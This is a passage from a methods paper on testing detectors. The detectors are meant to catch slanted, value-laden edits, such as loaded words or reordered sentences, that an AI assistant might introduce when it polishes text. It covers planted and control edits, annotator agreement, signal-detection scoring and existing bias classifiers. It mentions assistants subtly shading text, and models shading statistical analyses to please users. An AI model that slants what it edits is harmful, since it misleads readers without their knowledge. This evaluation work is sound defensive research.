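One workable rule is to count an edit as a change of emphasis if the fact it plays down still appears somewhere in the text. Two of the three headlines about the suffocation left out the man, but the report below them mentioned him, so choosing one headline over another changed only the emphasis. If the report had also left him out, choosing either of those two headlines would have removed a fact from the text. A tester who applies this rule to whole texts can score reorderings together with edits that drop a fact only from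 the headline, and report complete omissions separately.

### Why these edits are hard to plant and detect

The tester can record where a loaded word appears in the text, but the slant in order B comes from how the sentences relate to each other. A sentence-by-sentence comparison with order A would find at most two sentences in the same relative order and report the other two as deleted and reinserted. This looks like a major rewrite even though the wording is identical. As with loaded words, the comparison wouldn't show which changes matter.

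Most changes of order probably don't alter a reader's judgement. Four sentences can go in 24 orders, and swapping the last two in order B would hardly affect anyone's opinion of the council. Reordering can be harmless enough that one study of AI judges used it as a control edit. So the tester can't assume that a shuffled paragraph is slanted, and a detector that flags every change of order will raise many false alarms.

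Sentences in ordinary prose also depend on earlier ones through words like "it", "this" and "however", so an editor who moves them has to repair those links. The library sentences can be shuffled only because each repeats "library" or "Monday", which also makes them sound stilted. In a more natural text, a detector might flag a clumsy join without detecting any slant. The control edits therefore need to move about as much text and leave about as many awkward joins as the slanted ones.

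Tools that score words or single sentences have a more basic limitation, because they ignore the order of sentences. Lee and colleagues measure framing bias by taking a summary, discarding every word that also appears in a neutral reference text, and adding up the emotional intensity of the strongly positive and negative words that remain. With order A as the reference, order B would score zero, because no words would remain. Fan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, to find biased sentences in BASIL, but it read each sentence on its own. Such a system must give each of the four sentences the same label in both library paragraphs. A sentence-level classifier could in principle learn to react to a change of voice or an "although", because these appear within a sentence.

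Reading the whole paragraph removes that limitation, but a detector given only one text must again infer a neutral version, and the neutral order depends on the genre. News reports usually put the most important fact first, minutes follow the order of the meeting, and a charity appeal may deliberately open with the children.

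## Building the planted edits and scoring a detector

A tester can build a set of loaded words and a set of reordered paragraphs in much the same way. Chen and colleagues describe the steps most fully in their test of AI models as graders of scientific claims. Their edits make claims go further than the evidence, which is similar to shifting connotation but not the same. If "may improve performance in this basin" becomes "may improve performance in all basins", the new claim could be false, whereas changing "end" to "axe" still describes the same action by the council. The two kinds of edit are most alike when a writer adds a word like "substantially", which can both exaggerate a result and praise it. The steps are a good model for planting value-laden edits, but the detection rates for those edits may differ.

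### Choosing texts and writing one edit

A source text should leave room for the planted edit to change its evaluation. When Hassell and colleagues plant a fault to see whether a grade falls, they skip answers that already have the lowest grade. Similarly, a letter that calls the library decision a disgrace is a poor place to plant "axe", because the word could hardly make readers think worse of the council.

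The tester needs many texts that resemble what people give assistants to polish. Two edits planted in one paragraph share its topic and style, so a detector that does poorly on the paragraph will probably miss both. Spreading 200 edits across 200 texts therefore tests the detector better than putting them in 20. When several edits share a source sentence, Chen and colleagues calculate the margin of error by resampling whole source sentences instead of single edits. They also weight every source sentence equally, because otherwise a sentence full of hedges, which offers many places to plant an edit, would count for more than a plain one.

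Listing a text's facts before editing it lets a checker go through them one at a time afterwards, instead of relying on a general impression that nothing is missing. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) started from 60 news articles of 180 to 260 words and listed six to ten facts for each. A language model then produced nine slanted versions of every article by changing word choice, grammatical prominence or the order of information, each at three strengths, and kept a record of every change.

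Each planted text should contain one edit of one kind. To write each edit, Chen and colleagues gave a model a sentence, the evidence behind it and the name of one type of edit, such as removing a hedge. They told the model not to add facts, use phrases like "this study", change the register, or change the length by more than 10%. Even with such instructions, a model that rewrites a whole paragraph may make changes nobody requested. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, avoided this by having a model propose replacements for particular phrases in product reviews and a program swap them in, leaving every other word unchanged.

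In "The council will end Monday opening in October", for example, the tester might replace "end" with "axe" and change nothing else.

### Checking facts, length and register

Chen and colleagues checked the edits with a model from a different family than the one that wrote them. For each edit, the model compared the original and edited sentences and answered five questions: whether they state the same facts, whether the edited one covers more, what kind of change it contains, whether either points to a source, and whether their registers match. About 24% of the edits failed before any person saw them, mostly because the length had changed too much.

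A checker of planted edits should assess facts and tone separately. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which studies whether AI models shade their statistical analyses to please the user, has a model set one flag if the conclusion about the data is wrong and another if the conclusion holds but the language is more positive or negative than a neutral restatement would be. The checker could use the same two flags. "Axe" should set only the tone flag, changing "£40,000" to "£60,000" should set the factual one, and a control edit should set neither.

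Checking only whether an edit preserves the main assertion misses smaller changes. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had one model restate nearly 192,000 short claims in five styles and another reject any version that changed the main assertion. The second model rejected about 8%. In one of the paper's examples, the emotional style turns "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" into "Texas is the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan". "Legendary" is the intended judgement, but the sentence also adds his profession and drops Dallas. A detector could flag the edit because of those factual changes rather than its tone.

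The checker itself can also be tested with planted errors. Klein started with edits to product reviews that were supposed to leave the reviewer's opinion alone and that two models had approved. Klein then added one known error to each edit in a batch of these and ran the models on them again. Together the models approved no more than 8% of the edits that now reversed the opinion. But one of them, gpt-oss-120b, approved 58% of the edits that made the opinion clearly stronger or weaker in one set of reviews and 68% in another. Requiring approval from both models reduced this to 18% or less. These results matter because a test of value-laden edits needs a checker that can detect small changes in the strength of an opinion. However, each figure rests on only 50 edits, and gpt-oss-120b had written both the original edits and the errors, which is a good reason to use different models for writing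 and checking.

Klein also ran gpt-oss-120b and a different second model on restaurant reviews that people had already labelled. Requiring both models to approve each edit raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%, but it discarded half of the correct ones. This loss matters little if a model can easily write more edits, unless the discarded edits are the subtle ones.

### Having people label the direction

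Chen and colleagues found that using a model to check the planted edits can bias the test set. In an early version of their procedure, an edit that strengthened a claim was included only if the checking model agreed that the claim had become broader. The model rejected all twelve of the strengthening edits it considered, each time with a note describing the change as real but unimportant. Filtering this way leaves only edits that a model can already detect, so any similar model will score well on the set. Chen and colleagues then had people decide which edits to include and kept the model's judgments only for the record.

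Three paid annotators saw each pair of sentences in random order, together with the evidence. They didn't know which sentence was the original or what kind of edit to expect, and planted and control edits were mixed together. They could answer that sentence A claimed more than the evidence supported, that sentence B did, that neither did, or that they couldn't tell. They also had to quote the words responsible and say whether the two sentences stated the same facts. For the library, the equivalent question would be which version makes the council look better, with the same four answer options.

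All three annotators labelled all 478 pairs. On average, two of them gave the same answer 85.2% of the time, and on only two pairs did all three differ. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.776, on a scale where 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. This implies that they would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance.

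Before collecting any labels, the team decided to exclude any type of edit for which raw agreement between annotators fell below 0.75. They chose raw agreement because kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly every correct answer is the same. When the edit only made a sentence more formal, the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, almost always that neither version claimed more. Chance agreement was so high that kappa was only 0.324, so applying the threshold to kappa would have excluded one of the cleanest controls. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, since annotators who answered "neither" out of habit would also agree. Mixing the planted edits with the controls guards against this.

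| Type of edit | Pairs labelled | Pairs kept | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: widen the population | 42 | 34 | 0.857 |
| Planted: extend to another domain | 25 | 25 | 0.973 |
| Planted: strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 32 | 31 | 0.958 |
| Planted: turn one observation into a general rule | 45 | 26 | 0.852 |
| Planted: remove a condition | 35 | 33 | 0.867 |
| Planted: remove a hedge | 58 | 48 | 0.851 |
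| Planted: add an intensifier | 51 | 49 | 0.948 |
| Control: change the formatting | 20 | 20 | 1.000 |
| Control: make the register more formal | 55 | 54 | 0.976 |
| Control: reorder clauses | 23 | 22 | 0.971 |
| Control: pad the sentence | 59 | 0 | 0.689 |
| Control: restate something already named | 33 | 0 | 0.404 |

After the annotators' review, 246 of the 288 planted edits remained. The annotators rejected 19 of the 45 edits meant to turn an observation into a general rule, mostly agreeing that the edit had not changed the claim. Without this review, a detector would have been penalized for correctly ignoring those 19 edits.

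The controls did much worse, with 96 of 190 surviving, because padding and restatement both missed the threshold. To lengthen a sentence, the model had added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known". Each of these adds a claim that isn't in the evidence, even though it looks like filler. In a first batch of 46 pairs, a majority of annotators saw a change in the claim in 67.4%. Three revisions of the instructions didn't stop the model from adding such phrases. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list reduced that share to 10.9%. Someone planting value-laden edits would need a similar list, probably starting with "of course" and "after all".

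Agreement on the cleaned-up batch was still low, for another reason. One annotator judged that describing a thing more precisely, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", changed the sentence's claim in 32 of the 46 pairs, while the other two hardly ever did. The written guidance hadn't covered the question, so Chen and colleagues excluded the two types rather than settle it afterwards. Added descriptions would be even riskier in a test of connotation, where "the council, which raised its own allowances in May" could pass as a harmless elaboration.

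Readers may well disagree about slant more than about overclaiming, so a tester should expect to discard more edits at this stage when the edits are value-laden. Labelling also favours edits that people can see when they compare two versions. People rate "girls do just as well as boys" as fairly egalitarian, so an edit that introduces this wording might fail the labelling. It would then deserve a place in the set only if an experiment showed that it changes what readers think.

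### Choosing controls for the question being asked

Making a sentence more formal is a control when the detector judges claim strength but a target when it judges tone, so the tester has to decide what the detector should judge before choosing the controls. Chen and colleagues mistakenly listed added hedges among the controls, then removed them when they realised that a hedge weakens a claim. Hassell and colleagues' tool left out changes of length in one audit because the grading criteria rewarded depth, and a longer answer might deserve a better grade.

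*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses changes of sentiment as edits that should not change a verdict on the quality of an answer. Six graduate students compared 250 of these edits with the originals for factual consistency, coherence, completeness and overall quality. That check is sensible for a test of quality graders, but the same 250 pairs would be candidates for planted edits if the detector had to judge tone. A detector that ignored them all would be right every time in the first test and would miss every planted edit in the second.

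The same reasoning explains why reordering can properly be a control in one test and a planted edit in another. Chen and colleagues use it as a control, and in 22 of 23 cases most annotators agreed that moving a clause had not made the claim stronger. Liu plants it as a slanted edit, because the order of information can favour one side. The 22 reordered sentences could not serve as controls in a test of slant, since the annotators never considered whether the new order made anyone look better.

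In a test of value-laden edits, reordering can be either a planted edit or a control, and readers have to decide case by case. Moving the homework club from the second sentence of the library paragraph to the first, with the decision right after it, would probably count as a planted edit. Swapping the last two sentences of order B would make a useful control.

A control should also match its planted edit in size and position. For example, "The council will stop Monday opening in October" changes the same verb as the "axe" version and also uses a short word. Klein calls controls placebos and makes them by swapping neutral words for synonyms. Klein acknowledges that the placebos in the restaurant reviews were much smaller than the rewrites they were paired with. If planted edits change twenty words and controls change two, a detector that measures only the amount of change will look excellent.

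Some pairs should contain no edit, because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. Hassell and colleagues therefore grade every unedited item several times first. In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 4.0% of those repeats, and on 15.9% of items when the tool listed the grading criteria in a different order. Only the difference, 11.9 percentage points, is due to the reordering.

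The tester freezes the edits, labels, exclusion rules and scoring method before running any detector. Liu used ten separate articles to settle the instructions and the number of edits. Chen and colleagues wrote down in advance which result would refute their main hypothesis. They also had to keep each detector unchanged during the test. Services that offer many models may send requests for the same model to different companies, which can run it at different numerical precision, so the team specified the company as well as the model and discarded any answer that came from another company.

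### What makes a test too easy

The simplest way to inflate a detector's score is to build the planted edits from the same word list the detector uses. If the tester replaces "persistent" with "relentless" based on a connotation lexicon, a detector that looks words up in that lexicon will catch every such swap, but this shows only that both used the same list. The same problem arises when a classifier is trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus and tested on reversed pairs from it.

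The overlap is harder to spot when the detector isn't a word list. *MABPD* (2026), a bias detector made of several AI agents, gives its main agent definitions of ten categories of bias. Planted edits written from those definitions would be unusually easy for it to detect. The best protection is to use separate sources for the edits and the detector. If that isn't possible with a word-list detector, the tester can report a separate score for words that aren't on its list.

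Research on abusive language had a similar problem. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found that classifiers scored much lower on popular datasets under realistic conditions that reduced the bias in the data. The bias was most noticeable where researchers had searched for likely abuse instead of sampling at random, and it affected datasets with more implicit abuse more strongly. Connotation is also mostly implicit, so planted edits could be similarly affected, although nobody has shown that the effect would be as large.

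Length can reveal planted edits even after attempts to control it. In RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers, the preferred answer was deliberately kept no longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the clue, so that choosing the shorter answer was correct on 59.7% of pairs. In their own planted set, edits that broadened a claim lengthened the sentence by a median of 4.1%, while edits that made it more certain shortened it by 2.5%. They checked that the graders were not simply following length, and the bias they found worked against their main result. A tester can look for such clues in advance by training a simple program on length, punctuation and fragments of words. If the program can tell planted edits from controls, a detector can do so too without understanding judgement.

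Awkward writing is another clue that an edit was planted, and it is harder to remove. Klein had two language models read 100 approved edits, 50 of each main type. The models found something wrong or unnatural in 18% to 32% of edits that added or removed a mention of the reviewer, and in 36% to 42% of edits that added or removed a negation, depending on the model. For instance, "one-of-a-kind" had become "not ordinary", which is both clumsy and less enthusiastic. Controls therefore need to be as clumsy as the planted edits. Otherwise, a detector that only recognizes bad prose will appear to detect slant.

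When one edit combines several changes, the tester can't tell from a flag which change the detector caught. The instructions for introducing a bias in *BiasScope* (2026) let a model adjust the tone, emphasis and line of reasoning together, which may be fine for finding out whether a grader can go wrong. Adding more small changes also makes detection more likely, even if the detector is no better at catching any one of them. Liu's low, medium and high strengths of slanted wording contain two, four and six edits. If a detector had a 20% chance of catching each edit independently, it would catch at least one in 36% of the low-strength articles and 74% of the high-strength ones.

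A single edit can also be too strong. Almost any detector would flag a polished version that said the council would "butcher" Monday opening, so that edit would not separate good detectors from mediocre ones. An assistant is also unlikely to write it. In Liu's experiment, the three models identified the direction of the slant 9 to 16 percentage points more often at high strength than at low. A test set needs edits of several strengths, each scored separately, because the average across them depends heavily on how many strong edits the tester included.

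Hassell and colleagues reported a 7.5-point difference between two generators, which suggests that the choice of model to write the edits also matters. Using more than one model, and including some edits by people, makes it less likely that a detector has learned only one writer's habits.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Two proportions describe a detector's performance on the frozen set:

- sensitivity = planted edits flagged / all planted edits
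- invariance = control edits left unflagged / all control edits

The false-alarm rate is one minus the invariance. Chen and colleagues obtain a flag indirectly, by having a model grade both versions and counting a changed verdict as a flag. A detector can also report directly whether the edit changed the evaluation. In that case, recording the direction of the change it reports is useful, because a detector that labels "axe" as praise for the council has detected the edit but got its direction wrong.

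Averaging sensitivity and invariance gives 0.5 to a detector that doesn't read the text, whether it flags everything (sensitivity 1, invariance 0), nothing (sensitivity 0, invariance 1), or a random 30% of edits (sensitivity 0.3, invariance 0.7). Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of the two is possible, so a detector with perfect invariance can still miss any share of the planted edits.

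Reporting sensitivity alone is just as misleading, particularly with language models. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), a test of whether models notice changes to their own answers, avoids asking them directly whether they detected a change, because earlier research found a bias towards answering yes. In Liu's experiment, Kimi-K2.6 named both the kind and the direction of the slant in 31% of the slanted articles, compared with 13% for each of the other two models. But it also reported slant in 75% of the unedited articles. Some of those reports may have been correct, since a news article can be slanted before anyone edits it. Showing the detector a control edit next to its original avoids that ambiguity, because the detector has to judge the change and not the article.

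### A worked example

Suppose a detector flags 64 of 200 planted edits and 11 of 200 controls. These invented figures give rates close to the average of the seven language models in Chen and colleagues' study. Sensitivity is 64/200 = 0.32 (95% interval about 0.26 to 0.39). The false-alarm rate is 11/200 = 0.055 (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.10), so invariance is 1 − 0.055 = 0.945. Both intervals assume that each edit comes from a different text.

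A measure from signal detection theory, d-prime, combines the two rates without rewarding a detector for flagging more. Imagine that the detector gives every edit a suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off. The scores of the controls form one bell curve and those of the planted edits form another of the same width. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

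d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it. In the example,

d′ = z(0.32) − z(0.055) = −0.47 − (−1.60) = 1.13.

A detector that flags at random has a d-prime of 0, whatever share of edits it flags. At a d-prime of 1.13, the curves overlap considerably, and a randomly chosen planted edit would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen control about 79% of the time. The formula gives no finite value if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, so testers commonly add half a flag to each count and one edit to each total. With this correction, a detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing both score 0 if the planted and control sets are the same size.

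Now suppose a second detector flags 120 of the same 200 planted edits and 50 of the 200 controls. Its sensitivity of 0.60 is nearly twice the first detector's, but its d-prime is only 0.93. The second detector is set to flag more readily, and a fair comparison has to remove that difference. If it gives scores, the tester can compare the two detectors at matched invariance by raising the second detector's cut-off until it also flags only 11 controls, then counting the planted edits it still flags. If bell curves describe the scores well, it would now catch about 25% of the planted edits, compared with 32% for the first detector. This comparison is safer than relying on d-prime alone because, with real scores, the tester doesn't have to assume anything about the shape of the curves.

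Many language models give only a verdict, not a score. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each model for a grade on a scale and applied the cut-off themselves, choosing one that kept invariance at 0.90 or above. The matching was fairly loose, with invariance ranging from 0.906 to 0.979 at the chosen cut-offs. Each model's grades allowed between two and nine usable cut-offs, and one model repeated its own grade for the same item only 41% of the time. A more detailed scale doesn't help much if the detector uses only two points on it or can't use it consistently. It is also better to choose the cut-off on one set of controls and measure invariance on another, because a cut-off that fits the first set by luck will have overstated invariance there.

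Neither proportion tells a user how far to trust a flag, because that depends on how common value-laden edits are in ordinary polishing. In the test, half of the edits were planted, and 64 of the 75 flags, or 85%, were correct. Suppose instead that only 5% of real edits are value-laden. Among 1,000 edits, 50 are value-laden and the first detector flags 16 of them. It also flags about 52 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 16 of about 68 flags are correct, or roughly 23%. In general, if b is the share of edits that are value-laden,

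share of flags that are correct = b × sensitivity / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate).

| Share of edits that are value-laden | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 6% |

The absence of a flag is not very informative either, since about 3.6% of unflagged edits are value-laden, compared with 5% of all edits. Overall accuracy would hide these problems. The detector is right about 91% of the 1,000 edits, but a detector that flags nothing would be right about 95%.

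The false-alarm rate matters most here, and 200 controls are too few to estimate it precisely. Across its 95% interval, the share of flags that are correct ranges from about 15% to 35%, with 23% as the estimate. If sensitivity stayed at 0.32, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.7% for half of the flags to be correct. A detector with that rate would flag three or four of 200 controls, and even one that flagged none could have a true rate of around 1.5%. A tester who wants to know whether people can act on a detector's flags will probably need many more controls than planted edits.

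## Word lists and trained bias classifiers as detectors

The easiest detector to run on a planted set is a list of loaded words. Wikipedia publishes one for its editors, and a program could flag any edit that adds a word from it. But a lot of slanted wording isn't on the list. Recasens and colleagues tested the list on 230 sentences in which an editor had changed exactly one word for neutrality, and it picked out that word in only 10% of them. Trained detectors are meant to do better by learning from thousands of decisions by editors or annotators.

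### Finding the loaded word

The system that Recasens and colleagues built still uses word lists, but combines several of them with other clues. For every word in a sentence, it records the part of speech, the grammatical role, and whether the word appears on published lists, such as those of hedges, factive verbs, assertive verbs and subjective words. It also checks the two words on either side, and records how often editors of the same article had already changed that word for neutrality. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives each clue a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the word is the biased one. The word with the highest probability is the system's first guess.

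The team trained it on 1,843 sentences with one-word edits. They also gave the 230 test sentences to crowd workers, ten per sentence, and took the most popular answer as the crowd's first guess.

| Method | Right on first guess | Right within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 2% | 9% |
| Wikipedia's list of words to avoid | 10% | 10% |
| List of subjective words | 17% | 34% |
| Full system | 34% | 59% |
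| Crowd workers | 37% | 59% |

The gap between 34% and 37% is only seven sentences, so the system and the crowd performed about the same. Both scores were low, and individual workers did worse than the crowd, with 30% of their answers correct. The system and the crowd had the most trouble with words that are loaded only within a particular dispute. In the sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", both chose "eschew", although the editor had changed "orthodox".

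Pryzant and colleagues later built a neural tagger, a network that gives every word in a sentence its own probability of being biased:

pᵢ = σ(bᵢWᵇ + eᵢWᵉ + b)

- pᵢ is the probability that word i is biased.
- bᵢ is a list of numbers with which BERT represents the word in this particular sentence. The same word gets different numbers in a different sentence.
- eᵢ is a condensed version of the clues that Recasens and colleagues used.
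- Wᵇ and Wᵉ are weights, and b is a constant. The network learns all three from examples.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −4 gives 0.02. During training, the correct answer is 1 for a word the editor changed or deleted and 0 for every other word. The network also receives a marker for the article's topic, because neutrality edits are more common in some subjects than in others.

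BERT makes the tagger sensitive to context, whereas a word list has to treat every use of a word the same way. When Pryzant and colleagues joined the tagger to a rewriting program, the combined system kept "dominant" in a report of a boxer's "dominant performance" but deleted it from a phrase about "dominant peoples, religions and cultures".

They repeated the word-finding test on Wiki Neutrality Corpus (WNC) sentences, with more than 50,000 training examples.

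| Method | Found the editor's word |
|---|---|
| Linguistic clues alone | 39.5% |
| The words themselves | 58.4% |
| Both together (the system of Recasens and colleagues) | 61.7% |
| BERT alone | 74.4% |
| BERT with the clues and the article's topic | 75.9% |
| Crowd workers | 54.3% |

The older system's score rose from 34% to 62%, probably in large part because it had far more training data, although the test sentences were different too. The words themselves were much better predictors than the linguistic clues, which suggests that editors remove many of the same words repeatedly. That also helps explain why the tagger beat crowd workers by more than 20 points, since it had trained on edits like those in the test and they had not. The result shows that the tagger predicts editors' choices better than crowd workers do, but not that it identifies connotation more accurately in a cover letter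 or a council notice.

In the same study, the combined system rewrote 45.8% of sentences exactly as the editor had. This figure is easy to mistake for a detection rate, which would be the share of sentences in which the system found the right word.

### Classifying whole sentences

Every sentence in a word-finding test contains exactly one biased word, so the test can't measure whether a system recognizes a neutral sentence, as an edit checker must. A system that had to pick a word from "The council will end Monday opening in October" would pick one, even though the sentence is neutral. A sentence classifier can label a sentence unbiased, so its false alarms can be measured.

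Hube and Fetahu trained recurrent neural networks, which read a statement word by word while keeping a running summary, to tell biased statements from neutral ones. The biased examples were 1,843 statements that crowd workers had judged biased. The most accurate network was right 82% of the time when the neutral examples came from featured articles, which are Wikipedia's best. The best accuracy fell to 69% when the neutral examples were statements that editors had changed or deleted over point of view but that crowd workers considered neutrally worded. Both tests used the same biased statements, so the difference comes from the easier neutral examples. Detectors are likely to score higher on planted edits too if the controls are too easy to tell apart from them.

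The team also tried one of the networks on 100 statements that editors had changed in or removed from the article on abortion. Its accuracy was between 64% and 68%, depending on the training data, while calling every statement biased would have scored 52%. *It's All Relative* (Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser, 2023) reports that the best classifier Zhong and colleagues built in 2021 reached 73% on sentence pairs like those in the WNC.

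More recent classifiers are mostly trained on news. The usual dataset is BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), which has 3,700 sentences from 14 American outlets. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence as biased or not, and the majority label was kept. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives their agreement as 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. That is low for experts, and a sentence that split them three to two counts as much in a classifier's score as one they all agreed on.

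*HierBias* (Li, Yan and Dong, 2026) compared several classifiers trained on BABE. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when a classifier misses biased sentences or flags neutral ones. A perfect classifier scores 1. None of the classifiers was trained on BASIL, Fan and colleagues' collection of annotated news articles.

| Classifier | F1 on BABE | F1 on BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.623 | 0.581 |
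| RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) | 0.763 | 0.689 |
| DA-RoBERTa (RoBERTa with extra training on media bias) | 0.814 | 0.721 |
| bias-detector (another version of RoBERTa) | 0.831 | 0.738 |
| HierBias | 0.853 | 0.769 |

HierBias converts each sentence into a list of numbers, then adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding sentences. Without the second step, its score on BABE fell to 0.831. But BABE is a collection of separate sentences, and the preprint doesn't explain where the surrounding text came from, so the gain is hard to interpret. HierBias may also be no better than bias-detector, for which Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, reports a nearly identical F1 of 0.852, though on a different selection of test sentences from BABE.

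The precision, recall and accuracy that Ghosh reports imply that bias-detector flagged 80% of the biased sentences and about 8.4% of the neutral ones, while DA-RoBERTa flagged 70% and about 2.7%. (The paper's "false positive rates", 15.6% and 5.7%, are shares of a sample chosen for closer analysis, so they are not comparable with the rates above.) Bias-detector is more accurate overall, but DA-RoBERTa has the higher d-prime, at about 2.5 compared with 2.2. If only 5% of sentences were biased, about 58% of DA-RoBERTa's flags would be correct, compared with about a third of bias-detector's.

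Those numbers look much better than the ones in the previous section's worked example, but the task is easier. A biased sentence in BABE and a neutral one usually differ in subject, source and vocabulary, whereas a sentence with a planted edit may differ from its original by a single word.

### Asking which version is more biased

Suresh and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to classify a whole document as biased or unbiased, because people disagree about where to draw the line and it varies by subject and genre. A "biased" encyclopedia article may still be more objective than an unusually fair political speech. They therefore trained a model to predict which of two versions of the same Wikipedia article, from before and after a neutrality edit, was more biased. Their dataset contains almost 900,000 such pairs.

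The model gives each version a score s, and the difference between the scores determines the prediction:

P(A is more biased than B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 for version A gives 73%. The score combines contributions from all the words in the text, and a word's contribution depends on the topic. "Poorly", for instance, scored 324 in an article about a baseball player, where it criticised his performance, but 31 in an article on hydrogen storage, where it described how something burns.

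| Method | Chose the version from before the edit |
|---|---|
| Count of words on Wikipedia's list | 63.4% |
| Sentence classifier, averaged over the article | 76.0% |
| Pairwise model, one fixed meaning per word | 76.8% |
| Pairwise model, meanings that depend on context | 77.6% |
| One of the researchers, on 100 pairs | 74.0% |

The researcher's score has a margin of error of almost nine points, so it doesn't show that the models are better than a person. The labels aren't perfect either. When the team read 100 of these neutrality edits, they agreed that 82 had reduced the bias.

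Comparing scores before and after an edit works well because the two versions share a subject, a genre and nearly all their words. If the reporter's article about the library was already hostile to the council, that hostility raises both scores, so the difference between them mostly reflects the change from "end" to "axe". A score for the edited version alone would combine the existing hostility with the effect of the edit, and might flag a harmless edit to an angry letter but miss a slanted edit to a dull one.

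Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing two texts, not from training a model to compare them. The averaged sentence classifier in the table was trained only to label single sentences, yet it came within two points of the best pairwise model. Suresh and colleagues also cite De Kock and Vlachos's detector of promotional writing, which was right 64.3% of the time on single texts but 74.1% of the time when ranking two, although it wasn't trained to rank. Anyone with a classifier that gives scores can therefore run it on both versions of a text and subtract one score from the other.

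However, one version in the pairwise test is always more biased, which is why Suresh and colleagues left out false alarms. A real edit checker will be given many edits that don't change the evaluation, and almost any change of wording will move the score slightly. The tester would still have to use control edits to set a cut-off, and the 77.6% accuracy on forced choices doesn't measure sensitivity at that cut-off.

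The score also measures how much bias a text contains, not whom it favours. The words with the highest scores include "superb" and "brilliant" as well as "horrible" and "ruthless". If an assistant changed "a brilliant decision" to "a horrible decision", the judgement would be reversed, but both versions could get similar scores. The score is probably poor at detecting edits that swap a loaded word for its opposite, so a planted set should include some.

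### Strong words, mild words and order

Ghosh examined the errors of the two BABE classifiers with SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output among the words of a sentence. Strong or judgemental words contributed much of the output, whether or not they were justified. "Illegal" raised bias-detector's bias score in sentences that the annotators had called biased and in some that they had called neutral. "Claims" had the same effect on DA-RoBERTa. Individual words contributed more strongly to bias-detector's false alarms than to its correct detections. The false alarms received an average probability of 0.80, so a slightly higher cut-off would leave many of them in place.

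A classifier like this would probably flag "A parent called the decision heartless", even though the reporter is only quoting someone. Comparing the original and edited versions would solve the problem if the quotation appears in both. It wouldn't help if an editor shortened "dumping that broke the law" to "illegal dumping", which adds a strong word but no new judgement. Such edits would make good controls.

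Mild words cause the opposite error. "The council finally ended Monday opening" contains nothing as conspicuous as "heartless", and whether "finally" carries a judgement depends on what the rest of the article says about the delay. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), which classifies kinds of bias in news, includes some that readers cannot identify from a single sentence. Scoring the whole article doesn't necessarily help. Suresh and colleagues' model gave the *Washington Examiner* a low bias score, although the ratings site AllSides places it on the centre-right. The team read its articles and found that the slant came from giving some views more space than others, with little loaded wording for the model to detect.

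Performance also drops when the texts change. Every classifier in Li and colleagues' comparison scored lower on BASIL than on BABE, although both are collections of American news. HierBias scored 0.084 lower. Part of the drop may come from BASIL's many examples of informational bias, which depends on what a writer includes. Suresh and colleagues' model did rank news outlets plausibly outside Wikipedia, with Reuters at the bottom and openly partisan outlets such as *Daily Kos* and *Townhall* near the top. But these rankings average over many articles, which hides errors that would matter for a single edit.

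The same model also scored amendments to draft European laws, which are closer to the edits an assistant makes. The amended paragraphs scored higher on average than the originals (11.8 compared with 9.7), and many of the largest increases came from partisan language. In one of these, the original said member states might benefit from support for reforms. The amendment said they had not benefited and that the reforms had "massively swelled the ranks of the unemployed". The score rose from −0.41 to 19.61, but the amendment changed the factual claims as well as the tone, and a bias score can't separate the two.

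No detector that scores words or sentences separately can catch a reordering of whole sentences, as in the two library paragraphs. The simpler pairwise model is one such detector and would give the two paragraphs a probability of exactly 50%. The context-dependent pairwise model and HierBias use the position of words or sentences, so they could in principle respond to a change of order. But Wikipedia's edits would give them few examples of reordering to learn from. Of the 280,538 neutrality edits to single statements that Hube and Fetahu collected, only 601 moved the statement to a different section.

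## Similarity and entailment measures as detectors

Bias classifiers are designed to detect loaded language, whereas developers of rewriting tools usually check whether the rewritten text still means the same as the original. If "axe" changes the meaning of the library sentence, such a check might detect the change without any training on examples of bias.

### Three checks for preserved meaning

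The first check uses an encoder, a program that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Texts with related meanings should get similar vectors. The usual measure of how similar two vectors a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when they don't. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) illustrates the method with "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today", which it treats as having the same meaning. That example is awkward for a test of value-laden edits, because changing "cold" to "freezing" in a hotel review would make the complaint harsher.

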